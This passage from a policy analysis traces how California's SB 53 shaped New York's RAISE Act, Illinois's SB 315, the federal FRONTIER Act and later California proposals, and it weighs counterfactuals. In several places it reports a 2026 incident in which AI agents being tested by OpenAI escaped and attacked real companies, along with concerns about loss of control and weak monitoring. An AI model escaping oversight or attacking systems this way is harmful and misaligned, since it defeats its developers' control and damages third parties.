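The sponsors of New York's law did get some provisions that go beyond SB 53. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days from discovery. Developers must also describe in detail how they "handle" risks, while SB 53 requires them to describe their approach. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the law, but no California agency has that power under SB 53.

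New York is the clearest example of SB 53 limiting what another state enacted. Hochul could offer legislators a text that another large state had already enacted, and threaten a veto if they insisted on more. Bores told City & State that some in the industry were claiming SB 53 was the limit for AI safety law. He thought the final agreement showed it was "merely a first step". The New York law is stricter than SB 53 in places, but it doesn't require testing or give victims a new way to claim compensation.

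SB 53 may also have saved the RAISE Act. Without an acceptable substitute, Hochul might have vetoed the bill. The case shows that a governor can use a modest law to resist a stronger one, but it isn't evidence that Newsom did so, because no frontier audit bill reached him in 2026.

### Illinois's SB 315

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the act as modelled on the California and New York laws.

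Most of its structure comes from SB 53. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the same duties to publish a framework and transparency reports. It also requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and it gives victims no right to sue.

Illinois legislators also copied SB 53's weaknesses. Their definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The Hugging Face attack exposed this gap in California that same month.

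Large developers must have an audit every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have shown competence in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements or departed from them. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which it must also send to the state. In California, by contrast, a company that volunteers for an audit under the 2026 laws can keep the report to itself.

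The Illinois audits check whether each developer complies with a framework it still writes itself, so Illinois has not adopted a full testing mandate. They resemble the audits that California legislators cut from SB 53 in 2025, but start two years earlier than those would have.

Illinois also shortened the deadline for most incident reports to 72 hours, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster and other accounts, including the Senate Republicans', though CSIS gives 15 days. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must file details of their ownership each year and pay a share of the cost of oversight.

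Illinois's SB 315 had been dormant since April 2025. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the year's first amendment on 11 May 2026, and by 29 May the bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Companies already knew the text from California, which probably made quick passage easier. The audit requirement had a separate history, since Illinois and Michigan legislators had already introduced frontier AI bills with audit requirements by November 2025.

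### What Illinois shows about California

The Illinois legislature approved frontier audits before the July attack on Hugging Face and despite Trump's order, which shows that a legislature could do this without a public accident first. OpenAI had supported the Illinois bill that spring, so California legislators could have expected less resistance to audits than in 2025.

That leaves causes particular to California. Legislators in Illinois were writing their state's first frontier law and could include audits from the start, whereas those in California would have had to reopen a compromise only months old. The ceiling view predicts this difference. But Illinois also had a different governor and a sponsor who was still pursuing the subject, so the comparison can't show that SB 53 held California back.

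The Illinois law was built on SB 53, which also makes it awkward evidence for the ceiling view. SB 53 may have discouraged further action in California while encouraging it in Illinois. That explanation is plausible, but three state laws are too few to establish a pattern.

SB 53 may not be the source of every feature the three laws share. CSIS found that the same companies, academics and advocacy groups had worked on frontier rules in several places at once, and that some state legislators had coordinated their bills. The threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and SB 1047 used it before SB 53 did.

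More distinctive details are better evidence of SB 53's influence. California legislators cut the bill's casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50, and New York and Illinois later also adopted 50. CSIS found that SB 53 was also the first of these state bills to include loss of control as a separate risk. Together with Hochul's nearly identical proposal, these details make it very likely that legislators elsewhere worked directly from California's law.

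### The argument over a federal standard

Newsom and Wiener promoted SB 53 as a model for the country. Wiener argued that it made companies more open without hindering development. He also thought the companies' opposition was a healthy sign that the law was "actually doing something".

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, disagreed in its November 2025 paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The paper called the law a good first step on transparency but "woefully inadequate" for the whole country. Even if a company found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model it had already released, SB 53 would not require it to reduce that risk.

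The group objected that nobody routinely checks whether companies keep their promises. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so the state might catch only the worst violations. The law also sets no minimum standard for those promises. A company could announce that it did almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considered the risk unimportant, or abandon an earlier commitment by publishing a new policy.

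The paper also proposed giving the government emergency powers and letting a federal agency change which models and developers the law covers. The argument for letting an agency update the law applies much less to California. The group expected the state's legislature to amend SB 53 when necessary, because it passes hundreds of bills a year, while a federal amendment can take years even when most people agree on it. The same law could therefore be a good starting point for California but an unwelcome limit on further regulation if Congress adopted it.

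On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which addresses all four objections. They had published an earlier version in June as part of a wider discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The table compares the federal bill with the three state laws on the points the paper raised.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
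|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Developer discloses evaluators' involvement | Developer discloses evaluators' involvement | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Annual compliance audit; continuing assessment of the very largest developers |
| Standard of safety | Developer's own framework | Developer's own framework, described in detail | Developer's own framework | Federal minimum requirements for frameworks; for the very largest, a model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk |
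| Updating | Legislature amends the law | State office can make rules | Legislature amends the law | Federal official sets framework requirements and can raise coverage thresholds |
| Emergency power over models | None | None | None | Commerce Secretary can restrict or suspend a model |

U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) clearly borrows from SB 53. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, the harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and most of the contents of a framework. But it counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. The June draft had already dropped SB 53's requirement of actual harm, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so the federal drafters had corrected that weakness before the Hugging Face attack made it obvious.

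The bill's strictest duties apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. These developers would have to hire a licensed verification organization, which could see unredacted records at any time. The verification requirement has origins other than SB 53. Fathom, the advocacy group that sponsored California's SB 813, says it developed the independent verification model (Fathom, 2026). Fathom has an interest in claiming credit, but McNerney had proposed bodies to certify AI models in SB 813 six months before Newsom signed SB 53.

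The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent verification and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It would probably block the independent testing that Newsom proposed in November, but it would preserve general laws, presumably including the ones California is using against OpenAI.

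The sponsors defended this as a single national standard in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, preferred it to "a fifty-state patchwork". The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress passed it, SB 53 would have helped create a stronger federal law that also limited what California could do next.

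### Rival explanations for the turn to mandates

Official concern about frontier models was rising before the July attack. CSIS dates the White House's new interest to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Officials considered requiring review before release, but in June settled for a voluntary scheme. In July, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that a bipartisan bill as serious as the FRONTIER Act would have been "a pipe dream" not long before (Los Angeles Times).

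The incidents best explain the proposals that have no basis in SB 53. A CSIS analysis that ended in June found that the kill switch had lost support since SB 1047 and was absent from the newer state bills. By November, after AI agents had escaped and attacked real companies, Newsom was proposing both a kill switch and a power to limit automated AI research. Both measures address the fear that people could lose control of AI systems, and SB 53 contains nothing like either.

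SB 53 probably had more influence on the companies. A developer that already publishes a framework for California has less to do when another state requires one. Morrison Foerster advised developers preparing for the Illinois law to start by checking the documents they had written for California or New York. Auditing an existing framework also demands less of developers than a new system of regulation would.

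But the companies had other reasons to change their position. Their leaders were worried about automated AI research, and OpenAI wanted national rules. Supporting similar laws in several states can help create a template for Congress, especially if the federal law then replaces the state ones. In 2024, before SB 53, Anthropic had already predicted that outside testing would become compulsory, so the bill can't be the source of its position.

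Newsom would have had national ambitions without SB 53, and they don't explain why he chose these particular mandates. A governor who hopes to become president could also gain from staying on good terms with the AI industry. The election doesn't explain the timing well either. It may have encouraged candidates to discuss AI, but Newsom wasn't on the ballot, and Becerra committed to most of the report's ideas only after he won.

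SB 53 did make the change easier to present, because Newsom could describe independent verification as the next step in a law he had signed. This modestly supports the base view, since it concerns how he justified the change more than why he made it.

### Direct traces in California

SB 53 had little influence on the two audit laws that Newsom signed on 9 September, because legislators introduced them before he signed SB 53. Its influence is much clearer in his order nine days later and in the November report. They proposed outside checks on the frameworks that SB 53 requires, a wider definition of the incidents that developers must report under it, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. The Office of Emergency Services, which already receives the incident reports, would also investigate after a shutdown order.

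Officials mostly cited SB 53's weaknesses as a reason to go further. In July, the Assembly privacy committee pointed to the audit clause dropped from SB 53 and compared the law unfavourably with SB 315. Weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the Americans for Responsible Innovation paper quoted him as saying that it "does a little, not enough". That remark is hard to reconcile with a commitment to defending the law's balance.

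In September 2026, Wiener and the New York and Illinois sponsors described their laws as the strongest state frontier AI laws enacted "(so far)". Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) also warned in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

There is less evidence that companies have used SB 53 to resist new rules in California. OpenAI said in February that it had complied with SB 53, but it was responding to an accusation that it had broken the law. In August it asked the state to strengthen SB 53. The account of the industry claiming that SB 53 should be the limit concerns New York and comes from Bores, who was on the other side of the negotiations. A company could have made the same argument privately to California legislators without it appearing in the public record.

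The disclosures that SB 53 requires have had less visible influence on what followed than its definitions have. Supporters hoped that published frameworks and reports would reveal problems for legislators to solve. The autumn debate instead drew mainly on attacks that had already happened and on disclosures that companies made for other reasons. The state has yet to publish its first official summaries, so the supporters' hope has not been fully tested.

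### If California had passed no law in 2025

If Newsom had vetoed SB 53, as he did SB 1047, the attack on Hugging Face would probably still have happened, because SB 53 sets no standard for how a developer contains the agents it is testing. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had much the same reasons to call for oversight.

The ceiling view also depends on California passing a stronger law in this version of 2026. That seems unlikely before the summer. Newsom would have rejected two frontier bills in a row, and a legislator trying again would probably have offered him a bill at least as mild as SB 53. After the attack, the lack of any frontier law might have made legislators more willing to act, but they would have had about five weeks to write one.

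Without SB 53, the state would probably have been worse prepared by autumn. Officials could still have borrowed definitions from SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, but they would have had no binding frameworks for auditors to check and no reporting system to improve. They might well have started by proposing disclosure requirements. This comparison therefore favors the base view, though SB 53 may have given the state only a few months of preparation.

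SB 53's effect on other states is also uncertain. Without it, Hochul would have had no California law to offer in place of the RAISE Act, and New York might have ended up with a stronger law or with none. Illinois legislators could have used their own earlier audit proposals, but they would not have had a text that companies had already accepted.

### If Newsom had signed SB 1047

The legal effects SB 1047 would have had are easier to judge because its text is known. Its yearly audits, its shutdown requirement and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction would all have been in force by the time of the Hugging Face attack. The audits would have started two years before those in Illinois.

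It is much less clear whether this would have prevented the attack. SB 1047's ban on risky releases would not have applied to a model that OpenAI was still testing. A shutdown capability would have helped only if OpenAI had known that its agents were loose, and it says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Earlier audits might have found the weak monitoring, but auditors would have had little experience with the new audits SB 1047 required.

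Estimating the political effects is close to guesswork. If SB 1047 had become law, companies might have challenged it in court or campaigned harder for Congress to override it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year pause on state AI regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Some senators might have voted differently if California had already been enforcing a much stricter law.

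Other states might also have been slower to follow SB 1047. CSIS found that the most burdensome frontier AI proposals had failed while more modest ones became law, and experts told it that even committed supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found SB 1047 too burdensome. But this pattern partly reflects Newsom's veto. If he had signed the bill and the industry had stayed in California, legislators elsewhere might have concluded that strict rules would not drive companies away.

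This comparison shows more about what California lost through the 2024 veto than about the effect of SB 53, which did not displace SB 1047. The stronger law that California gave up in 2025 was the July draft of SB 53, which would have required audits from 2030. If that clause had survived, no compulsory audit would have taken place by December 2026, but the duty would already have been in law, and legislators could have spent the 2026 session debating whether to bring the date forward.
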